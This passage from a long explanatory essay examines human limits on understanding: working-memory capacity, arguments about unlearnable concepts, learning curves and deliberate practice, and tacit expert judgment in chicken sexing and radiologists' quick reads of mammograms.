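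The number four depends on how researchers count variables. Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction involved four variables, the three causes and the result. The 2005 paper instead counts a four-way interaction as four variables, which would have been five under the earlier method. Either way, experienced people failed on problems only slightly more complex than the ones they could solve.

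The drawback of chunking is that the relations inside a chunk are unavailable for as long as it remains a chunk. Halford and colleagues illustrate this with speed. A driver who sees 60 km/h on a dial can treat speed as one item. A physics student can then combine two speeds and a time to get acceleration, and combine acceleration with mass to get force, without relating more than four variables in one step. But the driver can't tell from the dial what would happen to the speed if the car covered the same distance in half the time. To work that out, the driver has to unpack speed into distance and time, which takes up the capacity that chunking had saved.

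People who can neither chunk a problem nor break it into steps may simplify it without realizing it. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three variables and analysing them two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be right, but the analysis would miss anything that depended on all three. The University of Queensland (2005) warned, when it announced the later results, that overloaded workers might simplify problems in the same way and make the wrong decision.

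### From limited capacity to unlearnable concepts

These findings suggest an argument that some concepts are beyond human capacity:

1. People can relate only about four variables in one step.
2. Training gives people larger chunks but does not raise that number.
3. Some truths relate more variables than that, and nobody can break them into steps or pack them into chunks without losing part of the truth.
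4. To have the concept of such a truth, a person would have to grasp the whole relation in one step.

If all four premises hold, no human could learn the concepts in question.

The evidence for a limit of about four is good, but the evidence that training cannot raise it is less direct, because SF practised remembering lists, not relating variables. However, the participants in the 2005 experiment had years of relevant experience and still failed on five-way interactions.

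The third premise is harder to defend than it looks. Halford and colleagues give a simple example of a relation that cannot be split into smaller ones without losing information. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park and Mark played soccer at the park. Two separate lists, one of who plays which game and one of where each game is played, preserve all of this information. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. Someone reading the two lists would then wrongly think that John might have played soccer there too. Only a single list of person, game and place together records the facts correctly. A relation among ten variables, or a hundred, can also be impossible to split.

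But a truth can depend on a hundred variables without anyone having to think about all of them at once. For example, take the question of whether Miller's string of 18 binary digits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, and if the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing the other 17 gives no clue. Yet a child can find the answer, which is odd because there are nine 1s, by moving a finger along the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1, remembering only the current word. To support the third premise, someone would need a truth for which no such procedure exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

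Halford and colleagues allow for such procedures, since they measure a task's complexity by the easiest strategy available to people. They add that someone who cannot represent a task's structure cannot plan a strategy for it and will need to learn one from somebody else. Limited capacity may therefore hinder discovering a concept more than learning it. Someone might still discover a procedure without a teacher, by luck or by starting with smaller cases.

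Writing helps even more. With two values for each variable, a five-way interaction has 32 bars. Anyone can pair them up and subtract to get 16 differences, then pair those up to get eight, and so on until one number is left, which is the size of the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions. The academics who scored no better than chance could easily have done it on paper.

Whether they would then have the concept of a five-way interaction depends on the fourth premise. They could define it, recognize it in new data and work out what follows from it, which is enough under the working definition of a concept. They probably couldn't grasp all of it at once, but as Vlerick and Boudry argue in their reply to McGinn, being able to represent a truth is different from finding it intuitive. If having a concept required grasping all of it at once, physicists would lack many of the concepts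 they use every day.

Limited working memory is therefore a good explanation of why people do not picture some concepts or take in others, such as very long proofs, as a whole, but it is a much weaker reason to think that any concept is beyond their capacity. Cowan notes that chunks could in theory keep growing forever, since each takes up only one place in working memory, whatever its size. If every new chunk combined four old ones, a chunk with ten layers would contain more than a million basic items.

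Each layer takes time to learn, however. Stephen Wolfram (2025) writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that people learning the more abstract parts of the programming language he designed spend months or years getting used to particular cases. They then often grasp the general idea quite quickly, but can usually go up only one level at a time. A concept that needed enough layers would take longer than a human life to learn, even if every step were easy.

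### Closed minds and universal ones

Philosophers have also argued that some concepts are unlearnable, for reasons that have little to do with working memory. McGinn's argument is about how a type of mind forms concepts. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues from biology, noting for example that rats can learn many kinds of maze but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In his view, children can learn a grammar from limited evidence only because their inborn abilities rule out most of the alternatives. If people's ability to form scientific theories works the same way, the structure that makes some theories easy to find will make others impossible to find.

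This is plausible as a claim about what comes naturally to people. But the rat has no way to write down the junctions and no teacher to explain division. People have extended their abilities many times with aids such as writing and teaching, so Chomsky would need a reason to think some theories are out of reach even with such help.

Fodor argued, more radically, that learning can never add anything that a person's existing concepts could not express. To learn a concept, he thought, a person must form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it, which requires already being able to think the hypothesis. If he is right, people can never grasp a truth that no combination of inborn concepts can express. For a long time, Fodor accepted the consequence that most of the concepts for which people have single words are inborn.

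The chess program CHREST supports this only in part. It adds patterns to its network without first stating a hypothesis, so new units of knowledge can come from exposure alone. But its tests only check which piece is on which square, so however long it studied chess positions, it could not learn that an opponent looks nervous. Every learner starts with some set of basic distinctions. The crucial question for people is how much they can build from theirs. It seems to be a great deal, since some five-year-olds eventually learn quantum mechanics.

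The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything any mind could. Part of the case comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process, then no mind can do anything that such a computer could not. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a program step by step. Other minds could be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with tools.

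Following the steps of a computation is different from understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand could play a strong move with no idea why it was strong. Deutsch's claim about explanation therefore needs more support than the theory of computation provides.

Time also limits what a person can understand. Wolfram puts the number of connections between neurons in a human brain at about 100 trillion. A person who simulated them by hand at one connection per second would need about three million years to go through them all once. People could therefore be universal in Deutsch's sense and still not live long enough to learn some concepts. To understand another mind's idea, a person needs a much faster method than simulating that mind.

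Wolfram's essay is mostly about when there is a shortcut to predicting what a process will do. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out is to run through every step. He thinks the world is full of such processes but also contains endless "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that allow a shortcut. He argues that brains survive by finding these regularities and compressing what they perceive into concepts. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a bigger brain could handle many more, along with more deeply nested sentences. It might also have abstractions that people can't grasp. He compares a person in its company to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

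The comparison with the dog assumes that the gap would be of the same kind, but Wolfram's own experience partly suggests otherwise. Most higher abstractions do not feel structurally different to him once he understands them, and programming ideas that seemed obscure decades ago now just take education. He suspects that reaching higher levels takes both education and raw ability, which is a reasonable guess, but he has no measurements of how much each contributes.

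Nobody can test a bigger human brain, but young children can be tested, and their capacity is smaller than an adult's. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things in one decision and most five-year-olds can relate three, compared with four for young adults. In an experiment described by Halford and colleagues, young children were told that a red block goes above a green one and that the green one goes above a blue one. They found it easier to build the tower than to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. Predicting the answer requires combining both relations, but a child who builds the tower can deal with one relation at a time and then look at the result. An adult who finds a five-way interaction by doing 31 subtractions on paper uses the paper much as the child uses the tower.

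## What decades of practice add

If people build new concepts on old ones, and each layer takes time to learn, then how far someone gets depends partly on how long they keep learning. Psychologists have good data on this for simple skills, because they can time a person doing the same thing thousands of times. Their data on careers of thirty or forty years are much patchier.

### The power law of practice

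Practice makes people faster, but each gain takes more practice than the one before. The best-known formula for this is the power law of practice,

T = B × N^(−a),

where T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time it took on the first, and a sets how quickly the time falls. Take a = 0.3. Doubling N multiplies the time by 2^(−0.3), which is about 0.81, so every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%. A thousandfold increase leaves about an eighth of the original time.

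At this rate, ten times as much practice roughly halves the time a task takes. If someone does a task a hundred times every day, the time halves between day 10 and day 100, and again by day 1,000. The next halving takes until day 10,000, more than 27 years after the start, and the one after that would take more than 270 years.

The psychologist Ted Crossman made the law famous in 1959, partly with data from ten women who operated cigar-making machines. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, report that even workers who had made more than ten million cigars were still getting very slightly faster. But the curve compares different women with different amounts of experience, and slow workers may have quit long before they had made that many. Researchers have since fitted the law to many other tasks, including the time Isaac Asimov took to write his books.

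Crossman thought that people speed up by trial and error. A worker happens to do the job slightly differently and keeps the change if it saves time. The better her current method is, the less likely a random change is to beat it, so improvements become rarer.

In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort objected that the power law describes averages rather than individuals. They found that one person's learning curve is usually closer to an exponential, in which each attempt removes the same fraction of the time the person could still save. Under the power law, that fraction shrinks with practice.

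Averaging exponential learning curves can produce something like a power law. Suppose two people can each save ten seconds on a task, and that each week one of them removes half of what remains of those ten seconds while the other removes 5%. In the first week, the average time left to save falls by 27.5%. By the eleventh week, the fast learner has almost nothing left to save, so the average falls by only about 5%. Learning seems to have slowed, although neither person's rate has changed.

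In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the 17 data sets behind the objection with better statistical methods. Some kind of exponential curve, usually one that allowed for a slow start, fitted best in 15 of them, and the simple power law fitted best in none. Three of the four researchers were retesting their own conclusion on data they had chosen, but the result is still strong. Crossman's explanation may still be right, because when Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a random search for better methods, both kinds of curve fitted the results almost perfectly.

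The choice of curve matters a great deal over decades because an exponential levels off. Someone who removes 5% of the remaining avoidable time each week has made 93% of the possible savings after one year and more than 99% after two. Thirty more years of the same practice would add almost nothing. If someone keeps improving for that long, the most likely reason is that they have changed how they do the task.

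### Plateaus and leaps

A worker can get faster for years without acquiring a new concept. People can also improve their memory for a subject while understanding almost none of it. *In Search of Templates*, by Gobet and Jackson, describes an experiment that showed this with two students who didn't know the rules of chess. In each of 15 sessions, the students studied 20 positions for a minute and a half each and were then tested on how well they recalled positions seen for five seconds. On game positions, their recall rose from about 18% of the pieces to roughly 35% for one student and 42% for the other. Their largest chunks grew to about eight or nine pieces, while the number of chunks they recalled stayed at around three or fewer.

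By the end, the better student's recall was close to the 40% that Gobet and Waters report for weak club players, though the two tests were not identical. The students had learned only to remember what the board looked like, while a weak club player can also plan an attack.

People are more likely to form new concepts when they find a different way to do a task. Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, had nine students play 248 five-minute rounds of Space Fortress, a video game psychologists designed for research. The average score rose smoothly, but no individual's score did. Each player had stretches with little progress, temporary losses and sudden gains, which Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt call plateaus, dips and leaps.

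In the game, the player flies a ship around a fortress. Ten well-spaced hits make the fortress vulnerable, and two quick shots then destroy it. Mines also chase the ship, and the player can't damage the fortress while a mine is on the screen. A new mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or the previous mine.

One player tried destroying the fortress so quickly that no mine could appear. This took great skill, but it gave up the points for shooting mines. The player's score fell by about 20%, and the player dropped the idea after one game. Much later, in the nineteenth hour of play, the player's flying and shooting got worse, and in the twentieth the score rose sharply. The game's records show that the player had begun to bring the fortress to the point of destruction and then wait, with the ship aimed where the next mine would probably appear. After shooting the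 mine, the player could destroy the fortress at once.

After 25 hours, another player worked out that shooting a friendly mine counts as a hit on the fortress. Since 70% of mines are friendly, it is better to stop at nine hits and shoot a friendly mine for the tenth, which saves about three points each time. The game's designers had not anticipated these strategies.

These concepts are modest, but they meet the definition because a player can state them, apply them in any round and reason about when they will fail. Destefano and Gray inferred from the records that the dip in hour 19 came from experimenting with a new way of flying. That is plausible, but tiredness could have played a part. Two detailed cases can't show how often a dip leads to a discovery. Gray and Lindstedt think psychologists have wrongly treated dips as noise for more than a century.

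People can improve suddenly at a task without learning a new concept. Timothy Rickard gave people problems such as whether F + 9 = O, which they first checked by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions, they simply remembered the answers. Evans and colleagues report sudden improvements of this kind in 71% of Rickard's learning curves.

### How much deliberate practice explains

Anders Ericsson, who helped train SF to remember 79 digits, argued that experts gain little from experience alone and much more from the right kind of practice. In 1993, he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer described this as deliberate practice, in which a person works repeatedly on a particular weakness and uses feedback to correct it. Matuschak's *Implicit practice* quotes their example of a baseball batter, who may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with one or two testing a given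 weakness. With a dedicated pitcher, the batter could face several hundred in the same time.

Ericsson and his colleagues drew their main evidence from violin students in Berlin. The best students estimated that they had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with about 5,300 for good students and about 3,400 for future music teachers. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. Ericsson (2006) contrasted this view with the traditional one, which credits experience and innate talent.

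In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the available studies and found that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These percentages measure how much practice accounts for differences between people, not how much of one person's skill comes from practice. If all chess players had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even though none of them could play well without it.

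In 2019 Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study, with interviewers who didn't know which group each student belonged to. By the age of 20, the weakest group had practised for about 6,000 hours, while the good and best groups had each practised for about 11,000. Hours of practice explained about a quarter of the variance, which is substantial but much less than in the original study.

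Ericsson replied that the pooled analysis had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, because no teacher had designed them to fix an individual's weaknesses. When he and Kyle Harwell kept only the studies that they thought met the definition, practice explained considerably more of the variation in performance. His objection was fair for the professions, where researchers often have little to count except years on the job. But Macnamara and Maitra had also asked the violinists about practice that a teacher had designed, and it predicted performance no better than practising alone did. Thousands of hours of practice probably separate a good violinist from a mediocre one but don't explain what sets the best apart from the good.

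### How the best performers developed

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues, including Macnamara and Hambrick, looked for that something else in data on 34,839 adults who reached international level in fields such as sport, chess, science and music. They report that the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults are nearly 90% different people, and that the same is true of international athletes.

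The 90% is easy to misread because it is the share of people in either group who were not in both. By this measure, two groups of ten with five members in common would still be 67% different. The separate figures for athletes are clearer. Of international juniors, 18% went on to compete internationally as adults, and 28% of international adults had done so as juniors. An international junior was also about 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach that level as an adult. Early success strongly predicts adult success, but it is so rare that most athletes who compete internationally as adults did not have it.

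The more surprising results come from comparing the very best with those just below them. World-class athletes had started later than national-class athletes, improved more slowly, and practised their main sport less and other sports more. German Nobel laureates took longer to become full professors than winners of the top national science prize, and had more experience in other disciplines. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, those that lasted tended to come from composers who had written a lot of music overall but fewer earlier operas in the same genre.

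Some of this evidence is thin. The chess comparison is between 15 players who reached the world's top three and nine who ranked fourth to tenth. The top group was 48 rating points stronger at its peak and had been 62 points weaker at age 14, but a few unusual careers could produce differences of that size. Güllich and colleagues reasonably point out that comparing only elite performers would normally weaken a link between early and later success, not reverse it. Still, nobody assigned these people to play a second sport or study a second science, and those who did may have differed in other ways from the start.

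The review offers several explanations. People who try many fields may be more likely to find one that suits them, or may avoid the injuries and burnout that end other careers. Neither would mean that they had learned anything from breadth. Varied experience may also make people better learners, because they meet more kinds of problem and more ways to solve them. Only this last explanation has much to do with concepts, and the existing data can't separate it from the others. But it fits well with the finding that scientists, artists and film directors tend to have their "hot streaks" of highly influential work after several years in varied fields or styles, much as the Space Fortress player experimented before the leap.

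### Late careers

Chess players usually peak in their 20s or 30s, according to Güllich and colleagues, while people in most professions peak in middle age. Ratings measure players only against their opponents, so they can't show whether a player's moves have become worse. In 2020, Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners instead used a chess program to judge the moves in some 24,000 games from world championship players and their opponents since 1890. The quality of play rose steeply until the early 20s, peaked at around 35 and later declined. A player of 60 has seen far more chess than one of 35, but the extra experience evidently doesn't make up for the effects of aging.

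Medicine might seem a better place to find benefits from long experience, since doctors don't have to calculate against a clock. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors in 2005. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in only one did they do better on every measure. Many of the evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current standards of care, and someone who trained thirty years earlier had learned different ones. The review is therefore better evidence that many doctors don't replace old knowledge than that they lose the skills they had. But it does count against the idea that years of ordinary work reliably make an expert better. (Radiologists, whose judgments depend heavily on the number of scans they have seen, may be a partial exception.)

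The essay *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off* cites a study in which twenty extra years of experience was associated with about one additional death for every hundred elderly patients a doctor treated. Age and experience rise together in all such studies, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from either.

### Why people stop improving

Someone who has stopped improving may be on a plateau, from which further progress is possible, or at an asymptote, a level that nobody could pass by practising more. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* argues that researchers should distinguish the two because they need different remedies. Their causes also differ, with some lying in the learner's life and others in the task.

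Ageing is clearly a limit of human life rather than of chess. The rules are the same for a player of 60, and a learner who didn't age would avoid the decline that ageing causes. The working day, the need to earn a living and a finite lifespan are also limits of human life.

People's motivation and the demands of their jobs also affect when they stop improving. Once a typist is fast enough for the office, she has little reason to work at typing faster. The blog The Marginalian (2013) calls this the "OK plateau", where people put a skill on autopilot and stop caring whether it improves. Deliberate practice is largely a way to avoid this plateau. It is tiring and often dull, which may be why many people with decades of experience have done very little of it.

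Poor feedback comes partly from the task itself and partly from how people organize the work. A hospital could tell its doctors what happened to each patient after discharge, but a forester who tries a new way of planting oaks must wait decades to see the result. A change in surroundings can also make a skill that was working well less effective. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) attributes a drop in performance during long practice at an assembly task to a mismatch between the person's skill and the work environment.

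The task alone determines how much there is to learn about it. An adult who has learned never to lose at noughts and crosses has nothing more to learn about playing it perfectly, however long they practise. Most subjects are much richer, and people usually reach the limits of a method long before they have learned everything about the subject. Evans and colleagues note that performance can level off when one method stops producing gains, then improve again when the person finds a better one.

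A learner on a plateau may not be able to tell whether there is nothing more to learn or they just haven't found it yet. The Space Fortress player whose score jumped in hour 20 had been on a plateau since hour 15, and the scores up to then gave no sign that a better method existed. A club chess player can tell there is more to learn because grandmasters exist. The best player in the world has no stronger human to learn from, and so can't tell from results against people whether the game has more patterns to find.

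## Judgments that experts cannot explain

Stronger players often can't explain what they know to someone learning from them. Chess masters hardly ever mention the chunks they seem to rely on heavily for memory. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term "tacit knowledge", wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

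Experts may be unable to explain a judgment because they don't know what cue they are using. They may also know the cue but find it hard to convey in words, or they may give an explanation that is wrong.

Birdwatchers often don't know which cue they use to identify a bird. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) describes how experienced birdwatchers recognize a bird by its "jizz", or overall look, even when they can't make out any single feature. Jizz is reliable but not infallible. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognized. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. In 1940, when Britain urgently needed people who could tell aircraft apart, its expert plane spotters didn't know how they had acquired the skill or how to teach it. The new training centres had to develop their courses partly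 by trial and error.

Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists follow to keep their balance. When they start to fall, they steer towards the fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not keep a beginner upright.

Fluent readers can give a false explanation of their own skill. Most have the impression that they recognize whole words at a glance. The psychologist Guy Van Orden asked people whether a word named a flower, then showed them "rows". They often said yes, and more often than for "robs", which looks about as much like "rose". They had evidently converted the letters into sounds without noticing. Their mistaken idea of how they read did not make them worse at reading, so a skilled person can hold such an idea for a lifetime.

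### What chicken sexers do

Philosophers and psychologists often cite chicken sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex for hatcheries, as people who know something without knowing how they know it. Horsey quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) gives a less mysterious account, based on watching the work and interviewing professionals. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and gently opens the vent under its tail to expose the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, looked at each bead for about half a second under magnification and a bright lamp. Professionals can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

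The sexers knew they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had practised on live birds while experts checked their answers. They estimated that it took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of that time learning rare "types" of bead. Some hatcheries demanded 99% accuracy. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with less than about 97% accuracy would have owed it money.

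Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the important area in each of 18 photographs. Comparing the circled areas, they noticed that the male beads bulged, while the female ones were flat or curved inwards. They explained this, with sketches, on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. One group of novices sorted the photographs by sex, read the sheet and sorted them again. Five professionals sorted the same photographs.

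| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Correct if weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Another 16 novices who tried twice without the sheet got slightly worse. The instructed novices also started making the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the instructed novices' scores and the professionals' scores across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

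But a minute of reading did not make anyone a better chicken sexer than people with decades of experience. The photographs mostly showed difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from photographs. With a live chick, they could vary the pressure of their fingers and watch the bead change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar derived their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it may fit those photographs better than it fits chicks in general. The sheet also did not cover how to handle the birds, which takes dexterity and a sensitive touch.

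Even so, the experiment shows that most of what the professionals saw in the photographs was easy to put into words, but hard to find. People had farmed poultry for thousands of years before anyone discovered a visible difference, in Japan in the 1920s, and Biederman had looked at the photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing one. The sexer who saw "nothing there" may well have been right about a rare bird. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognize the rarest types by matching them to remembered examples, and suggest that an album of such types could save trainees years.

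### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists' hunches are harder to explain. One of the researchers who studied these hunches told WBUR (2016) that radiologists often say something like "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Earlier research had provided some evidence that they could be right. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest X-rays for a fifth of a second to experienced radiologists, who noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

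In 2013 the psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues found that radiologists, unlike non-experts, could tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones better than chance after as little as a quarter of a second. The radiologists could not say even roughly where the abnormality was. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), by Evans, Haygood and colleagues, reports four follow-up experiments on 49 breast radiologists. The radiologists saw each image for half a second, rated how likely it was to be abnormal and, in three of the experiments, clicked where an abnormality was most likely to be.

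Raw accuracy is a poor measure of this skill, because a radiologist who called every mammogram abnormal would catch every cancer. Psychologists instead use d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images the radiologist calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images she calls abnormal. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 69% becomes +0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 31% becomes −0.5, so d′ is 1. A more cautious radiologist with 50% hits and 16% false alarms also has a d′ of about 1. Someone guessing has equal rates, so their d′ is zero.

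| What the radiologists saw | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with an abnormality | 1.14 |
| Only the breast with the abnormality | 1.16 |
| Only the opposite breast | 0.59 |
| A small patch containing the abnormality | 1.47 |
| A patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 0.33 |
| A patch from the opposite breast | 0.40 |

A d′ of 1.14 means about 72% correct if half the images are abnormal. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016) gives a slightly higher figure, 75%. When the radiologists saw both breasts, 21% of their clicks landed in the right area, compared with 18% for random clicks, but the difference is not statistically reliable.

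The result for the opposite breast is the most surprising, since that breast contained no visible abnormality. Weak traces throughout the breast could explain it. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast, and combining eight independent signals of equal strength multiplies d′ by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Traces in every patch could therefore give a combined d′ of 0.9 to 1.1, enough to account for the radiologists' impressions of whole breasts. But their d′ for the opposite breast was only 0.59, so either the patches contain much of the same information or radiologists cannot take it all in within half a second.

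### Three years before a visible cancer

If the signal comes from tissue far from any tumour, it might appear before the tumour does. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, tested this with 59 observers, again using half-second glimpses. For 41 of the observers, half the mammograms came from women who would have a visible cancer three years later, and half from women who stayed free of cancer for at least three years.

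The 21 observers from the United States had an average d′ of 0.21 and the nine British radiologists 0.22. Eleven British radiographers, who read mammograms but are not doctors, also scored 0.21, which suggests that the skill comes from looking at images and not from medical knowledge. All three results were reliably above chance, but tiny. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that an observer will rate a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. Both groups of radiologists scored 0.54 and the radiographers 0.53. A different analysis, which allowed for the ratings' tendency to bunch together, gave AUCs of between 0.60 and 0.62.

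The remaining 18 observers saw the same mammograms mixed with others that showed visible cancers. They did well on the visible cancers (d′ = 0.88) but could not reliably detect the future ones (0.13). Six of them, who worked only on breast images and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year, scored 1.0 on the future cancers, almost as high as on the visible ones. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe picked out this group after seeing the data and would like the test repeated. If these six averaged 1.0 and all 18 averaged 0.13, the other 12 must have averaged about −0.3, so they tended to rate the future cancers as healthier than the normal mammograms. Inexperience could explain a score of zero but not obviously a negative one, so chance may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

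In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) did find the signal in a mixed set, with 23 radiologists. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe think those radiologists succeeded because they read more mammograms. Among their own first 41 observers, the number of mammograms read in the past year explained 20% of the variance in d′, while years of experience explained almost none. This fits broader evidence that years on the job are a poor guide to skill. But in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) studied readers who had proved unusually good at the task, and report that neither years of experience nor weekly reading volume explained their advantage. Reading more mammograms probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation.

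### How much a hunch is worth

Half the images in the 2016 and 2019 experiments came from women who had cancer or would develop it, except in tests that showed one breast or a small patch at a time, where the share was higher. In ordinary screening, about three women in a thousand have cancer. A radiologist with a d′ of 1, using the 69% and 31% rates above, would correctly flag two of those three women and wrongly flag about 309 of the other 997. Only about one in 150 of the women she flagged would have cancer. Evans and her colleagues suggest treating the signal as a risk factor, like dense breast tissue, that might justify closer monitoring, rather than as a diagnosis.

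Hunches are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions. Only 13 were consistent enough with their own earlier ratings to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the usual minimum for reliability (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent improvement when people could look for as long as they liked.

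Expertise also doesn't make a radiologist notice everything odd about an image. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't see it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were far better than untrained people at finding nodules, but none of the untrained people saw the gorilla either, so expertise had not caused the radiologists to miss it, though it had done little to help them see it. A radiologist's sense that something is wrong seems to cover only the kinds of abnormality she has learned to look for.

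### The search for the cue

Evans and her colleagues first tested two obvious explanations. One was asymmetry between the breasts, but radiologists did just as well when shown only one breast. The other was breast density, a known risk factor, but other radiologists' density ratings barely correlated with the abnormality ratings made after a half-second look.

They then separated fine detail from coarse structure. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and its spatial frequencies describe how closely packed the waves are. Keeping only the low frequencies leaves a blur, while keeping only the high ones leaves edges and fine texture. With the blurred mammograms, d′ fell to 0.26, but with fine detail alone it was 0.97, about the same as for the intact images (1.06). This was unexpected because people usually get the gist of an ordinary scene from its coarse structure first.

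Siviengphanom and colleagues looked for the cue with machine learning. They averaged 13 readers' half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms and kept the quarters rated most and least suspicious. They then trained a program to tell the two groups apart using 130 measurements of each image. Its AUC was 0.79 overall and between 0.69 and 0.84 for particular types of mammogram. Four of the five most useful measurements describe how brightness varies: its range, standard deviation, how lopsided its distribution is and how much of that distribution lies at the extremes. The fifth, "cluster shade", measures lopsidedness in the brightness of pairs of pixels.

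These measurements predict what radiologists will find suspicious, but radiologists may not use them. Shuffling all the pixels would destroy the texture but leave the first four measurements unchanged. Removing the coarse detail from a mammogram also drastically changes its distribution of brightness, yet the radiologists in the 2016 study did about as well without that detail. They may be responding to something in the fine texture that tends to accompany these differences in brightness.

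Evans and Kyle-Davidson (2024) faced a related problem in *What Makes up the Gist of Abnormality in Mammograms?*. They could find measurements that separated normal from abnormal tissue, but it was not obvious what these measurements looked like in a mammogram. So they generated artificial mammograms that exaggerated the important measurements, then ran them through a neural network trained to classify patches of tissue to see how each measurement affected its classifications.

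More recent work has mostly tried to predict cancer directly instead of explaining radiologists' impressions. *Machine learning-based classification of histological subtypes of invasive breast cancer* (2025) uses texture analysis of MRI scans of the opposite breast to classify the type of tumour. *Radiomics-based mammographic abnormality identification via radiologist annotations* (2026) starts from the premise that numerical measurements of an image can capture information invisible to the naked eye. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that AI risk scores from mammograms change differently over the years in women who later develop cancer than in women who do not.

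AI systems may use part of the same cue as radiologists, but nobody has shown this, and there is some evidence that the two differ. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) found that adding radiologists' half-second ratings to a leading deep-learning tool improved its detection of cancer, so the ratings contained information the tool had missed. The ratings also had little or no association with what radiologists reported after a detailed reading.

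Careful inspection does not easily reveal what the machines are responding to, either. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a review of mammograms that an AI system had placed in the riskiest 5%, all from women without cancer. Radiologists judged 56 of 60 to be negative when they had earlier mammograms for comparison, and 35 of another 60 when they had none. Some of the high scores may reflect real risk that the radiologists couldn't see, and others may be errors.

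### When someone can find the words

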